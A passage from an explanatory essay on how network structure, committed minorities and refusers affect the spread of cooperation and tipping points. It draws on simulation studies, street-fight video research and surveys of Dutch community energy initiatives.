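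A bridging tie therefore helps cooperation spread when one of the two people it connects already cooperates, but hinders it while both are still waiting. This suggests that a keen group should tip before it makes contact with others. At this level of turmoil, a keen cooperator with eight cooperating friends and one defecting contact is almost certain to keep cooperating. Bruggeman and Sprik did not test this sequence of tipping first and making contact later.

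### How many ties it takes to convert a clique

Even a group that cooperates fully may fail to get a neighbouring group to cooperate. Suppose, ignoring turmoil, that nobody in a clique of ten cooperates yet, while everybody in a neighbouring group does. Each member of the clique joins once a third of their contacts cooperate. A member has nine contacts inside the clique, so with b ties to cooperators outside it, the share of their contacts who cooperate is b/(9 + b). Four ties give 31 percent and five give 36 percent, so the first member to join needs five outside ties.

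The rest of the clique does not follow, because each of the other nine members has only one cooperating contact out of nine, or 11 percent. They will join without bridging ties only after three members have converted. The second member needs just three bridging ties, because the first is already a cooperating contact, and the third needs two. Ten ties in total can therefore convert the whole clique, but only if they all go to these three members.

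| Bridging ties added | Who gets them | Members who join |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | One member | None |
| 10 | One member | 1 |
| 10 | Every member gets one | None |
| 30 | Every member gets three | None |
| 10 | Three members get five, three and two | All 10 |

If each bridging tie replaces a tie to a defector inside the clique, the three members need only three, two and one bridging ties, six in total. Committed members who swap places with their neighbours, as in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, have a similar advantage, because a swap brings a cooperator into a neighbourhood without giving anyone more contacts.

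By the same arithmetic, bridging ties can stop a group from starting to cooperate. In a clique of ten with three committed members, each of the other seven sees three cooperators among nine contacts and joins. If each of the seven also has one defecting contact outside the clique, the share drops to three in ten, and nobody joins unless there is a fourth committed member. Once all ten cooperate, outside ties do little harm. A member with nine cooperating contacts could have 18 defecting ones and still keep cooperating.

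### Cohesive groups and wide bridges

Morris (2000), in *Contagion*, worked out when a behaviour can spread from a finite group through an infinite population. People adopt it once a certain share of their contacts have done so, and the contagion threshold is the highest such share at which the behaviour can still reach everyone. If people stand in a line and each know only their two neighbours, the threshold is one half.

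In Morris's setting, a finite group cannot convert an infinite population if people join only when more than half of their contacts have joined, however the ties are arranged. Each newcomer has more ties to members than to non-members, so the number of ties between members and non-members falls with every step. That number is finite at the start, so the spread must stop. In the stag hunt that Skyrms describes, a hunter needs three-quarters of the others to hunt stag, so a finite group of stag hunters could not convert an infinite population in Morris's setting.

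If people cooperate only when at least a third of their contacts do, a group of defectors can block the spread as long as every member has more than two-thirds of their contacts inside the group. In the clique of ten, someone with four outside ties has 69 percent of their contacts inside and keeps defecting. Someone with five has only 64 percent inside, so they convert if all five outside contacts cooperate. But the other nine still have eight of their nine contacts among themselves, so they can keep defecting.

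One of Morris's examples is close to the clique with one bridging tie per member. He arranges groups of m people in a line, where everyone knows all the others in their own group and one person in each neighbouring group. The contagion threshold is 1/(m + 1), which is 9 percent for groups of ten. Although ten ties link each pair of neighbouring groups, a cooperating group and a defecting one can coexist indefinitely if people require a third of their contacts to cooperate before they do.

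A few distant ties hinder contagion less when people have many local ties. Morris combines a line, in which everyone knows the nearest r people on each side, with a hierarchy that gives each person up to m + 1 further contacts. The contagion threshold is at least r/(2r + m + 1). With ten neighbours on each side and three distant contacts, the threshold is at least 43 percent.

Sociologists had long thought of distant ties as the best way to spread anything, because news travels quickly through acquaintances in other circles. Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, restrict this idea to simple contagions, such as news and diseases, for which one contact is enough. Risky or costly behaviour often needs encouragement from several people, and they call this a complex contagion. It requires a wide bridge, meaning one that consists of several ties. If a person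 needs a active contacts, the bridge on their ring-shaped network must have at least

a + (a − 1) + … + 1 = a(a + 1)/2

ties. For a = 3 that makes six, the same as for the clique whose members exchange inside ties for bridging ones.

Random rewiring can easily break a wide bridge, since each rewired tie leaves a gap, but it rarely creates one, because several ties must land in the same neighbourhood. Centola and Macy tested this on a grid of 40,000 people with eight contacts each. When people needed two active contacts to adopt the behaviour, a moderate amount of rewiring made it spread faster. More rewiring slowed it down, and once about 10 percent of ties were random, it suddenly failed to spread. When people needed three active contacts, it failed at about 3 percent.

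Centola and Macy point out that adding ties can never hurt if people respond only to the number of contacts who have joined. If people respond to the share who have joined, added ties bring in more non-members and can do more harm than rewiring existing ties. In the clique of ten, six added ties would be enough if members waited for three cooperating contacts, however many others they knew. Members who wait for a third of their contacts need ten added ties.

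Wide bridges often come from close friendships, according to *Complex contagions* (2022), because close friends tend to have other friends in common. Two staircases would therefore influence each other more if three friends on one staircase all knew the same three friends on the other than if nine people on each staircase had one acquaintance each on the other.

### When one contact is occasionally enough

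People sometimes join without waiting for a second or third contact. Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2018) argue in *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* that a small chance of this restores the advantage of long ties.

They begin with a ring of n people who each know the two nearest people on either side and join once two contacts have joined. Starting from two neighbours, the behaviour takes n/2 rounds to spread around the ring. They then keep the ties between immediate neighbours but replace the others with random long ties. Under a strict two-contact rule, the behaviour can no longer reach everyone. But if people with only one active contact join with a small probability q in each round, the time to reach everyone grows roughly as √n/q. For large n, the rewired ring is therefore faster if q is well above 1/√n, which is 0.1% in a population of a million.

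The behaviour first spreads along the ring through these early joiners. Once it has reached an unbroken block of roughly √n people, two of the block's long ties are likely to lead to the same distant person, who joins and begins a new block. This is likely for the same reason that two people in a small crowd are likely to share a birthday.

Eckles and colleagues also simulated how a behaviour spreads on real social networks from villages in China, India and Uganda and from American colleges. People with two active contacts always joined, and those with one had a 5 percent chance per round. Adding 10 percent more ties at random made the behaviour spread faster than adding ties between people with friends in common. In the Chinese villages, 10 percent more random ties sped it up more than even 25 percent more ties between people with friends in common.

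Centola and Macy had also tried thresholds with an element of chance and found that random rewiring still slowed the spread. The results differ because people in Centola and Macy's simulation reconsidered in every round, so someone who joined early often dropped out again. In the main model of Eckles and colleagues, nobody drops out, and their result holds only if dropping out is rare.

This also explains why accidental cooperation does not make up for the weakness of long ties in Bruggeman and Sprik's ten-clique simulation. An accidental cooperator among defectors returns to defecting as soon as the computer picks them again. Long ties are thus more likely to help an energy cooperative whose members sign a long contract than a protest that people can leave at any moment. However, Eckles and colleagues measure how fast behavior spreads and do not calculate how many starters are needed.

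### An intermediate number of bridges

Nematzadeh, Ferrara and colleagues (2014) looked at the number of starters in *Optimal Network Modularity for Information Diffusion*. They divided about 131,000 simulated people into two equal communities, gave each person 20 contacts on average, and placed all the starters in one community. Everyone else joined once 40 percent of their contacts had joined, and nobody left. They varied the share of ties that bridged the communities but kept the total number of ties the same.

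| Starters, as a share of everyone | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10% | Hardly anyone joined, however many bridges there were |
| 13% | The starters' own community joined if it had few bridges, and the other never did |
| 17% | Both communities joined, but only with an intermediate number of bridges |
| Well above 17% | Both joined as long as there were enough bridges |

If starters are 17 percent of the population and all belong to a community that contains half of it, they make up 34 percent of that community. This is close to the 40 percent of contacts a person needs to join, and some people will by chance know enough starters. If half of all ties are bridges between communities, starters make up only 17 percent of the average person's contacts in that community, and the behaviour doesn't spread. With too few bridges, it spreads through the starters' community but not beyond it.

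The fewest starters were needed when about 22 percent of ties were bridges. After the starters' community had joined, the average person in the other community had four or five active contacts out of 20, but needed eight. By chance, about one in twenty had eight or more, and they brought in the others. The best share of bridges depends on the threshold and the number of contacts. In the simulations by Nematzadeh and colleagues, it was higher when people had more contacts.

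Other models also have an optimal level of ties between subgroups. *Network Modularity Controls the Speed of Information Diffusion* (2019) finds that the level at which a behaviour spreads fastest depends on the number of starters and on how far the behaviour is meant to spread. *Emergence of simple and complex contagion dynamics from weighted belief networks* (2023) finds an optimal level for spreading new beliefs, but only when people need reinforcement from several contacts.

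### Finding enough like-minded people

These simulations begin with starters already in place. In *Homophily, networks, and critical mass*, Centola (2013) asks how ordinary people who weigh costs and benefits could become starters, and what kind of ties would let them find one another.

Centola's simulated population has 1,000 people. Contributing costs 1, and people value the complete public good at 600 on average, with a standard deviation of 200. At first, each contribution adds more to the good than the one before. By his formula, someone acting alone would gain from contributing only if they valued the good at more than about 1,800, and nobody does. The eighth member of a coalition would gain if they valued it at more than about 1,050. Around ten people do, and they will contribute if each can find seven others. Nobody has to enforce the agreement, since each member would lose more by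 leaving than they would save.

In the simulation, each person had 24 contacts and could form coalitions only with them. When neighbours on a grid had very similar interests (strong homophily), coalitions of eight formed and set off collective action in more than 80 percent of runs. As random ties replaced local ones, the success rate fell almost to zero because the keen people no longer shared enough contacts. Without homophily, coalitions of four or more never formed on any network. Random ties were harmless only when a coalition of two was enough, and in that case they helped slightly if there was no homophily.

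Centola finds that more homophily is always better. In the earlier models that showed harm from too much homophily, people learned of contributions only from their contacts. In Centola's model, everyone can see how much of the public good exists, so the first coalition doesn't need bridging ties to attract the others. This assumption is realistic for a strike or a street clean-up, but less so for a protest that the authorities keep out of the news.

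The size of the first coalition also depends on how much each person's benefit shrinks as more people share the good. If it shrinks in proportion to the number of people, half of the population must join that coalition. If it shrinks much less, 8 to 25 people can be enough to mobilise 20,000. So the case for tight clusters applies mainly to goods that many people can enjoy at once.

### Joining groups in which holding back pays

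In all these models, people have reason to contribute once enough others do. In *Conjoining uncooperative societies facilitates evolution of cooperation*, Fotouhi, Momeni and colleagues instead study a prisoner's dilemma in which a cooperator pays a cost c to give each contact a benefit b. From time to time, a randomly chosen player copies one of their contacts, with a slight preference for those who earn more. Fotouhi and colleagues count a network as favourable to cooperation if a single cooperator is more likely to take over a population of defectors than a single defector is to take over a population of cooperators.

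A single clique never favours cooperation, however large the benefit, but two cliques joined by one tie can. The next table gives the approximate benefit-to-cost ratio above which various networks favour cooperation, where each clique has n members and each star has n people around its hub.

| Network | Ratio of b to c needed | With n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One clique, or one star | None is high enough | – |
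| Two cliques joined by one tie | n² | 10,000 |
| Two cliques with one go-between | 2n²/5 | 4,000 |
| Two cliques with a chain of two go-betweens | 4n | 400 |
| Ten cliques in a ring | 5n/4 | 125 |
| Two stars joined at their hubs | 5/2 | 2.5 |
| Ten stars with their hubs in a ring | 29/18 | 1.6 |

Fotouhi and colleagues note that influence in this model reaches two steps, since people copy their contacts, whose earnings depend on contacts of their own. That probably explains why separate groups help. Inside a clique, defectors benefit from each cooperator as much as other cooperators do. But if chance fills one clique with cooperators and another with defectors, the cooperator on the tie between them earns more than the defector, so cooperation is more likely to spread across it than defection. A single tie is enough because people can copy one contact, whereas people who wait for a third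 of their contacts to change first would not respond to just one.

The gain from linking cliques is large in relative terms but may be of little practical use. The shared-bill scheme has a ratio of 3.9 (270 euros for the neighbours to 70 for the contributor). That would be enough for cooperation in two stars joined at their hubs, but far too little in large cliques. In an artificial network of 100 people in three communities, cooperation required a ratio of 99 in the largest community on its own and 35 in the whole network.

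Fotouhi and colleagues found the same improvement in friendship networks from schools and a karate club, where the whole network was always more favourable to cooperation than its separate communities. However, joining two groups that already favoured cooperation sometimes raised the ratio needed for cooperation. The model has no committed members, so it does not show how many a joined network would require.

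### Which ties suit which group

The models recommend different ties because they differ in how many contacts it takes to change someone's behaviour, and in whether the change lasts.

| Model | What changes a person's behaviour | Ties that help most |
|---|---|---|
| Bruggeman and Sprik | Accidents, and conformity to contacts | Small cliques, with bridges from a keen clique to others |
| Morris | A fixed share of contacts | Overlapping local ties, with few distant ones |
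| Centola and Macy | Several active contacts | Wide bridges between neighbouring circles |
| Eckles and colleagues | Usually two contacts, occasionally one, with few dropouts | Long ties to distant circles |
| Nematzadeh and colleagues | A fixed share of contacts, with no dropouts | Mostly internal ties and a moderate number of bridges |
| Centola | A coalition of contacts, then public news | Tight clusters of keen people |
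| Fotouhi and colleagues | Copying a contact, more often one who earns more | A few ties between groups, preferably between hubs |

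## Are zealots needed at all, and can committed refusers stop them?

In the conformity model, a clique can tip without committed or unusually keen members if enough people deviate from the majority by accident. Bruggeman and Sprik conclude that zealous initiative takers are unnecessary, although cooperation starts at a lower level of turmoil with them. The model also shows how many people who never cooperate are needed to prevent cooperation from starting.

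### Accidents instead of zealots

A crowd of 1,000 in which everyone watches everyone else needs about 333 accidental cooperators to tip, while a clique of ten needs only three. If the crowd consists of 100 such cliques, the three accidental cooperators can appear in any one of them, and the first clique to tip may win over others through bridging ties.

Larger groups are more likely to contain somebody who cooperates by accident. If each person has a 1 percent chance of doing so, at least one does in 10 percent of groups of ten and in 63 percent of groups of 100. This helped larger groups in Macy and Evtushenko's crowd, where a single accident could fill a gap between thresholds. But in the conformity model everyone has the same threshold, so one accident in a large group changes almost nothing.

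How long such accidents take to change a whole population depends on the network. Montanari and Saberi (2008), in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*, study players who gain by matching their neighbours but sometimes make mistakes. On a grid where people adopt a behaviour once two of their four neighbours have, a rectangular block of adopters stops growing because nobody outside it has more than one neighbour inside. If one person beside the block adopts by mistake, the people on either side of that person have two adopting neighbours, so they adopt too, and the behaviour spreads along the row. Mistakes can also shrink the block, but a block above a certain size tends to grow, and that size does not depend on the size of the population.

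When people know only those who live near them, the expected wait therefore doesn't grow exponentially with the population, but it does when everyone has ties to everyone or when ties are random. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) describes two corresponding routes to a new convention: noisy choices, which work best among clustered people, and committed individuals.

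### A crowd that already leans towards cooperating

According to Montanari and Saberi, occasional mistakes favour the "risk-dominant" behaviour in the long run. This is the best choice for someone who thinks that others are equally likely to do either thing, but it does not always lead to the better outcome. In Skyrms's stag hunt, the risk-dominant behaviour is hunting hare, so occasional mistakes would eventually turn a population of stag hunters into hare hunters, and the population would then mostly stay that way.

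In the conformity model, cooperation is always risk-dominant because Bruggeman and his coauthors set C higher than D. People can then join before half of their contacts cooperate. The higher value of C represents a good that people already value, and without it turmoil would not favour cooperation. *Evolution of Coordination in Social Networks* (2010) similarly finds that small errors help simulated networks settle on the better of two conventions, but in games where the better convention is also risk-dominant.

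The energy cooperative with the member discount lacks this advantage. Six households would have to join by mistake to fill it, but it could empty again if only four left by mistake. Over a long time it would be empty more often than full, even though every household prefers it full. Six committed households would prevent this by staying.

The assumption of conformity matters just as much. Under the shared bill, a household that calculates its own costs and benefits has no reason to contribute just because one household, or even nine, did so by accident. Bruggeman and colleagues limit their argument to people who cannot make this calculation and who identify with the group or its goal. They expect some of these people to start free riding after coming to understand the situation, unless norms prevent it. To support the assumption, the street-fight paper cites experiments in which more than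 half of the participants were conditional cooperators, provided they valued the public good. But those participants could see what a contribution cost, so the experiments are only indirect evidence of how people behave in a crowd in turmoil.

### How many refusers it takes

A committed refuser holds back whatever others do. If refusers make up a share p of a large crowd and everyone else conforms, the crowd comes to rest where

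M = S0 − pΔ + (1 − p)Δ tanh(ΔM/T)

As before, M is the average behaviour, S0 is people's interest in the good (0.25), Δ is half the distance between the two behaviours (0.75), and T is turmoil.

Imagine turmoil so strong that every conformist chooses at random. A conformist's behaviour then averages S0, or 0.25, while a refuser's stays at −0.5. In a group of six with two refusers, the four conformists add 1 and the refusers subtract 1, so the group leans neither way. In general the average is S0 − pΔ, and the bias towards cooperation vanishes when

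p = S0/Δ = (C − D)/(C + D)

which is one third for C = 1 and D = 1/2.

With more refusers than that, the crowd doesn't tip at any level of turmoil T. At M = 0, the right-hand side of the first equation is then negative, so it is below the left-hand side. At M = −1/2, where everyone defects, it is above. The two sides must therefore be equal somewhere in between. A crowd that starts by defecting gets stuck there, with fewer than half of its conformists cooperating.

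The next table gives new calculations from the same equation.

| Refusers | Critical turmoil | Share of the crowd cooperating just before it tips | Just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.241 | 12% | Over 99% |
| 10% | 0.257 | 13% | 89% |
| 20% | 0.281 | 16% | 78% |
| 30% | 0.328 | 21% | 61% |
| One third or more | The crowd does not tip | – | – |

A few refusers have little effect on how easily cooperation starts. If 10 percent of the crowd refuses, critical turmoil rises by 0.016, whereas 10 percent who always cooperate lower it by 0.092. Refusers have little effect because nearly everyone holds back at first, so they act as they would have as conformists.

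Refusers are also better at preventing cooperation than at ending it. When there is little turmoil, conformists who are already cooperating continue as long as more than a third of the people they see cooperate, so two-thirds of the crowd would have to refuse to make them stop.

The limit of one third for refusers and the third of committed cooperators who can tip a crowd without turmoil are different quantities, and they are equal only because C is twice D. With C = 1.25 and D = 0.25, a sixth of the crowd could tip it by always cooperating, but two-thirds would have to refuse in order to block it.

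### Street fights on video

Bruggeman, Weenink and Mak (2021) also used their 42 videos of street fights to test the refuser limit. According to the latest version of their study, *Intergroup violence in bursts*, they found the clips by searching websites such as YouTube for "brawl", "street fight" and "assault". The public good is victory, which every member of a group shares, including those who stay out of the fight. The clips show 59 groups, not counting 25 people who faced a group alone. Of the groups, 24 were pairs, 11 had three members, and only one had more than nine.

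A researcher and one or two assistants, who did not know the theory's predictions, played each clip many times at half speed and then discussed how to code it. They counted people as fighters if they used force on someone's body, for example by punching, kicking or pushing. Non-fighters were those who did not fight while others in their group did. Some tried to calm things down, some stood by, and others could not fight for at least five seconds because somebody held them back, an obstacle blocked their way or they were hurt.

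The model predicts a burst of violence if non-fighters make up no more than a third of the group. Violence counts as a burst if at least half of the group, or both members of a pair, start fighting within about two seconds of the first fighter.

This prediction was correct for 45 of the 59 groups. On average, non-fighters made up 19 percent of groups with a burst and 49 percent of groups without one. The difference remained clear when the researchers simulated a 10 percent rate of coding errors.

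However, much of this agreement follows from the definitions. A burst cannot happen in a pair with one non-fighter, or in a larger group if more than half of its members stay out. The following counts come from the paper's list of cases.

| Non-fighters | Prediction | Groups | Groups with a burst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to a third | Burst | 29 | 19 |
| More than a third, but few enough to allow a burst | No burst | 5 | 4 |
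| Too many for a burst by definition | No burst | 25 | 0 |

Only the five groups in the middle row test whether the limit is a third rather than a half, and four of them contradict the prediction. Three of those had four members each, including two non-fighters. The fourth was the largest group, with 14 members, two of whom had disappeared from view before the violence began. Six of the remaining 12 fought.

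The other ten errors were groups that had few non-fighters but took too long to start. (The paper's text mentions 11 slow starts, but its list of cases shows ten.) Bruggeman and colleagues attribute the delays to local circumstances. Some fighters had to climb out of a car or get up from their seats on a train, and one opponent fell into bushes where only one person at a time could reach him. These explanations are plausible, but the paper offers them only for groups that did not fit. Local circumstances may also explain why some of the other groups did fit.

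The coders also had to identify non-fighters by behavior alone, so someone who was waiting for one more friend to join would count as a non-fighter, although the model treats that person as a conformist. Three students who did not know the theory coded 49 of the groups. By their coding, non-fighters averaged 18 percent in groups with a burst and 33 percent in the others. The second figure is at the predicted limit rather than above it.

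The videos are even weaker evidence that turmoil starts the violence. Turmoil preceded 37 of the 38 collective outbreaks, but the researchers collected no clips of quarrels that ended peacefully, so they can't tell how often similar turmoil leads to no violence. In the list of cases, groups in which at most one member fought had faced about four times as much turmoil on average as groups that fought together. This doesn't refute the model, because the measure adds up threats over time, so it is higher in longer confrontations.

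The search terms bias the sample toward incidents that somebody filmed and chose to post, and we can learn little from such small groups about a protest of thousands. Winning a street fight also harms the people on the other side, so a member who calms his friends down, though a refuser in the model, may benefit everyone else.

### Refusers who stand together

Nearly everyone in these groups could see everyone else, so it made no difference where the non-fighters stood. Bruggeman and colleagues note that in a larger network, refusers obstruct less if they cluster together. A refuser discourages the people watching, but if those people are also refusers, they would not have joined anyway.

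Suppose 30 people form three cliques of ten, and 12 of them refuse. With four refusers in each clique, every clique exceeds the one-third limit and none can tip. If instead ten refusers form one clique and the other two belong to the second, the second clique has 20 percent refusers and the third has none. Both can then tip, and nearly all of the 18 willing people may end up cooperating.

Having fewer ties makes little difference by itself. In simulations of fairly large networks, cutting the density of ties to a hundredth raised the critical share of refusers only from about 34 to 35 percent.

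Refusers have less power when adoption is permanent. Ruan, Iñiguez and colleagues (2015), in *Kinetics of social contagion*, simulated 10,000 people with an average of seven contacts each. People adopted a behaviour once a fifth of their contacts had, and a few adopted it spontaneously from time to time. By the paper's formula, a single starter could not set off a large cascade in this network, even without refusers. But because spontaneous adoption continued, everyone who did not refuse eventually adopted the behaviour.

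With few refusers, small clusters of adopters grew together and the behaviour spread quickly. At about 70 percent refusers, the rapid cascades disappeared, and as many people adopted spontaneously as followed others. The refusers slowed the spread but could not stop it. The 70 percent figure applies to a behaviour that spreads easily, where someone with five contacts needs only one adopter among them to adopt it too. *Local cascades induced global contagion* (2016) finds a similar loss of rapid cascades in a model of how people adopt online services.

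### Two committed groups

In the naming game, a committed tenth of the population overturns a convention when the old word has no committed defenders. Xie, Emenheiser and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of opinions on social networks*, gave both words committed speakers. The table, calculated from their equations, shows what the new word's supporters then need in a large population where everyone can talk to everyone.

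| Committed to the old word | Must be committed to the new word | Lead needed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.8% | 9.8 |
| 5% | 11.1% | 6.1 |
| 10% | 12.9% | 2.9 |
| 15% | 15.3% | 0.3 |

Committed defenders of the old word only slightly raise the number of committed challengers needed to replace it, much as a few refusers barely raise critical turmoil. Before the change, the defenders say what most of their neighbours say anyway. As defenders become more numerous, the lead that challengers need over them shrinks, because fewer uncommitted people are left to protect the old word out of habit.

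Still, the larger committed group does not always win, although *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions* summarizes earlier work as finding that consensus forms on the larger group's opinion. By these equations, 11 percent committed to the new word cannot overturn an old word with 10 percent committed to it, except by a very long run of luck. In a random network of 200 people with about six contacts each, 12.5 percent did prevail against 10 percent. The 12.5 percent is slightly less than the table requires, as expected when people have few contacts.

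Neither side can win completely, because the losing side's committed members never give up their word and keep teaching it to others. If each side's committed members make up 10 percent of the population and most people start with the old word, about 76 percent of the population ends up knowing only the old word, 14 percent only the new one and 10 percent both.

Once either group exceeds 16.2 percent of the population (√10 − 3), the tipping point disappears. The population then settles into the same mixture whatever its starting point, and extra committed members shift that mixture gradually. With 20 percent committed on each side, 43 percent know only one word, 43 percent know only the other and 14 percent know both. If one side grows to 25 percent, 56 percent know only its word and 32 percent know only the other. *Divide-and-rule policy in the Naming Game* (2023) likewise finds that dominance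 can shift suddenly or gradually, depending on the sizes of the two groups.

When the committed share on each side is just below 16.2 percent, chance can repeatedly switch the majority from one word to the other, as happened in a simulated population with 15.4 percent on each side. Xie and colleagues found the same overall pattern on random and scale-free networks, where the tipping point disappeared at or below 16.2 percent.

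The voter model also has no tipping point when there are zealots on both sides. Mobilia, Petersen and Redner showed that the split of opinion fluctuates around the ratio of the two zealot groups. If 10 percent of members are zealots for one opinion and 5 percent for the other, the first opinion holds a majority of roughly two to one.

Xie and colleagues suggest that committed groups may help explain why Americans have not reached a consensus on human-caused climate change. In their model, an even split lasts only if each side has people who would never change their minds, and they make up at least 16 percent of the whole population on each side. The study does not estimate how many Americans are this committed.

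## Do the thresholds hold outside the laboratory?

Most of the thresholds so far come from simulations or from groups of a few dozen people playing for small sums. Outside these settings, researchers can rarely tell who would keep up a new behaviour alone and who is only following others, so they usually count everyone who has visibly changed their behaviour. Reported critical masses range from 0.3 percent to about 40 percent, partly because studies measure different things.

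### An average of about a quarter

Everall and colleagues looked for a common tipping point in research on how norms spread through networks. They searched for studies published between 2001 and September 2023, checked the reference lists, and ended up with 60. They dropped 21 that covered only simple contagions, which can spread through a single contact. Thirteen papers gave 86 results tracking the share of adopters over time, and in 59 of these the new behaviour went from a minority to a majority.

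For those 59, the average tipping point was 24 percent in models and 27 or 28 percent (the paper gives both figures) in experiments and observations. Everall and colleagues put the range in which tipping is possible at 10 to 43 percent. Only 36 percent of the empirical cases had a tipping point of 25 percent or less.

This tipping point is not a share of committed members. Everall and colleagues define it as the share of adopters at the moment when adoption is accelerating fastest, and that moment exists even where there is no threshold. Suppose a habit spreads like a rumour, and each person who has it passes it on at a constant rate. A single starter is then enough. The share of adopters, F, grows in proportion to F(1 − F), and its acceleration is proportional to

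F(1 − F)(1 − 2F)

This expression is largest when F = (3 − √3)/6, which is 21 percent. Other S-shaped curves give other values, but a result of a fifth or a quarter does not prove that the group needed that many people to start changing. Everall and colleagues themselves ask for a better theoretical justification for the measure.

Researchers' choices also affect the average. In the naming experiment by Centola and colleagues, the successful minorities made up at least a quarter of the group from the start, so if they count as adopters, the recorded share can't be lower than that. Andreoni and colleagues set their societies' tipping points through the payoffs. Modellers choose how long people remember or how many contacts they need. A paper that reports many settings can also supply many of the 86 results.

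The average also leaves out 27 results in which the new behaviour never reached a majority. When Everall and colleagues include them, it falls to 21 percent. In some of these cases, adoption accelerated fastest at about 25 percent or below and then stalled, so a group can pass its "tipping point" without a majority ever adopting the behaviour. They conclude that a universal critical mass is not guaranteed and describe their work as an agenda-setting review. The average fairly summarises what researchers have simulated and tested, but a campaign can't use it to work out how many people it needs.

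Forecasts that use a threshold from the laboratory have the same problem. *Tipping to Climate Action* combines a climate model with the memory model that Centola and colleagues used. It assumes that people remember 25 conversations, which puts the critical committed share at 31 percent. The committed share starts at 10 percent, and each extreme weather event adds 1.4 percentage points, which then fade. The convention of inaction collapses before 2100 in about 40 percent of the simulations. But nobody has measured the threshold, the starting share or the effect of each weather event in a real population. The modellers chose their settings so that about half of the runs would tip, and they present the results as qualitative.

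### Which features helped

Everall and colleagues also recorded whether each feature of a network helped or hindered change, using 95 observations from 39 studies.

| Feature | Effect across the studies |
|---|---|
| Trust, clustering and social closeness | Mostly helped |
| Similarity between contacts (homophily) | Mixed, but helped slightly more often |
| Size of the network, timing of contacts, information about the whole population | Mixed |
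| Prominent people with many followers | Small and unpredictable effect, sometimes a hindrance |
| Widely differing preferences | Tended to hinder |

The agreement on clustering is weaker evidence than it seems, because the review covered only behaviours that people adopt after several contacts have, and clustering makes it more likely that several of a person's contacts will adopt together. Many of the studies are also simulations with this rule built in, like those on bridging ties. The mixed results for information probably reflect real differences between situations. In Andreoni and colleagues' experiment, an opinion poll encouraged change, while instant news of what others were choosing did not.

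Some field evidence offers support. Researchers from Utrecht and Rotterdam compared Dutch municipalities and found that strong ties within close-knit communities may play a significant part in the success of energy cooperatives, according to REScoop.eu's *How social networks drive renewable energy cooperatives*. Because the researchers compared whole municipalities, their results cannot show whether the people who joined were the ones with the strong ties.

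### Knowing the initiators

For *A social network perspective on involvement in community energy initiatives*, Goedkoop, Dijkstra and Flache (2022) surveyed 467 residents of eight Dutch communities where an energy initiative had recently begun. Residents with direct ties to the initiators were more willing to take part, whether the ties were strong or weak. Indirect ties, such as belonging to a local association that an initiator also belonged to, made no difference.

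We would expect this if initiators persuade the people they know, but also if they persuade nobody and simply know people like themselves. Suppose half of 100 residents care about the climate, and the initiators come from that half. An initiator is known to 30 of the 50 who care and 10 of the 50 who don't. Suppose also that half of those who care are willing to join, and a tenth of the others, whether or not they know an initiator. Then 16 of the 40 residents who know an initiator are willing (40%), compared with 14 of the 60 who don't know one (23%), even though the initiators persuaded nobody.

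| | Residents | Willing to join | Share willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know an initiator | 40 | 16 | 40% |
| Know none | 60 | 14 | 23% |

A survey of these residents would find a correlation between ties to initiators and willingness, even though the initiators have no influence. Causation could also run the other way, since people who like the idea may seek out the initiators.

Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing residents who care equally about sustainable energy. When Goedkoop, Sloot and colleagues (2022) accounted for people's own motivation for sustainable energy in *The Role of Community in Understanding Involvement in Community Energy Initiatives*, those who had more contact with other members of their community, or identified more strongly with it, were still more likely to be involved. This makes a shared interest in clean energy a less likely explanation, but people who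 know each other are alike in other ways too. In *Inclusive community energy initiatives?* (Goedkoop, Jans and colleagues, 2025), men and people with high incomes were more willing to join, partly because they had more contact with people already involved and felt more able to join. Environmental motivation did not explain the difference.

The finding that shared membership in an association had no effect is also hard to interpret. Perhaps only personal contact persuades people. But two members of a large sports club may never have spoken, and if so, they had no social tie whose influence could be tested.

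*A social network approach to community energy initiative participation* (Nientimp, Goedkoop and colleagues) suggests that network research could help initiatives that attract too few people, or always the same kind. If ties to initiators cause people to join, initiators should get to know residents outside their own circle, but this will achieve little if the ties only reflect similarity. One way to find out would be to choose at random which residents the initiators visit.

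A large field experiment in Honduran villages comes closer to this. Edoardo Airoldi and Nicholas Christakis encouraged selected villagers, in a population of about 24,700, to adopt new behaviour and tested whether it would spread. Everall and colleagues report that for some of the interventions, adoption rose strongly once 20 to 30 percent of people had been targeted. Because the researchers chose whom to target, the experiment is better evidence of cause and effect than a survey. But the targeted villagers were not zealots, because they were free to ignore the encouragement.

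### Too few people to run it

An energy initiative also needs somebody to do the work. In *Growing community energy initiatives from the bottom up*, Ghorbani, Nascimento and Filatova (2020) simulated 30 Dutch neighbourhoods over 40 weeks and based the residents' attitudes on a survey of 599 citizens. Residents consider taking part if they care enough about the environment, trust their community and expect to gain. They also pick up some of these attitudes from their contacts. Those willing to take responsibility can form a board, which proposes solar panels or a wind turbine. The others then join if they like the technology and would get their money back soon enough.

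In the survey, 8 percent of respondents were prepared to lead. With this share, about 14 of the 30 neighbourhoods founded an initiative, and on average 11 percent of residents would have supported one but had no board to support. Ghorbani and colleagues then tripled the share of potential leaders to 24 percent.

| Change to the simulation | Initiatives founded, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| None | 14 |
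| More residents with a cooperative outlook | 18 |
| Three times as many potential leaders | 24 |
| Residents copy a contact's attitudes fully, instead of moving a tenth of the way | 23 |
| Residents require less concern, trust and gain before taking part | 23–24 |

Most of the failed projects lacked leaders, and Ghorbani and colleagues conclude that leaders can be the main bottleneck. When residents were so demanding that hardly any initiatives formed, extra leaders still helped, while a more cooperative outlook made no difference. But the table shows that stronger influence between neighbours, or less demanding residents, would have helped about as much as tripling the number of leaders. Leaders also matter partly because the rules allow a neighbourhood without a board to found only rooftop projects small enough for the initiators to fund on their own.

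These leaders are more like the organisers studied by Marwell and colleagues than like zealots. They have to be convinced of the scheme like everyone else, and they contribute by making a proposal that others can accept. The simulation also has no tipping point like the one in the member-discount scheme, because residents don't become more willing to sign up when many others have. It supports the view that a few people can be indispensable, but it doesn't estimate a critical mass.

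### Where 0.3 percent comes from

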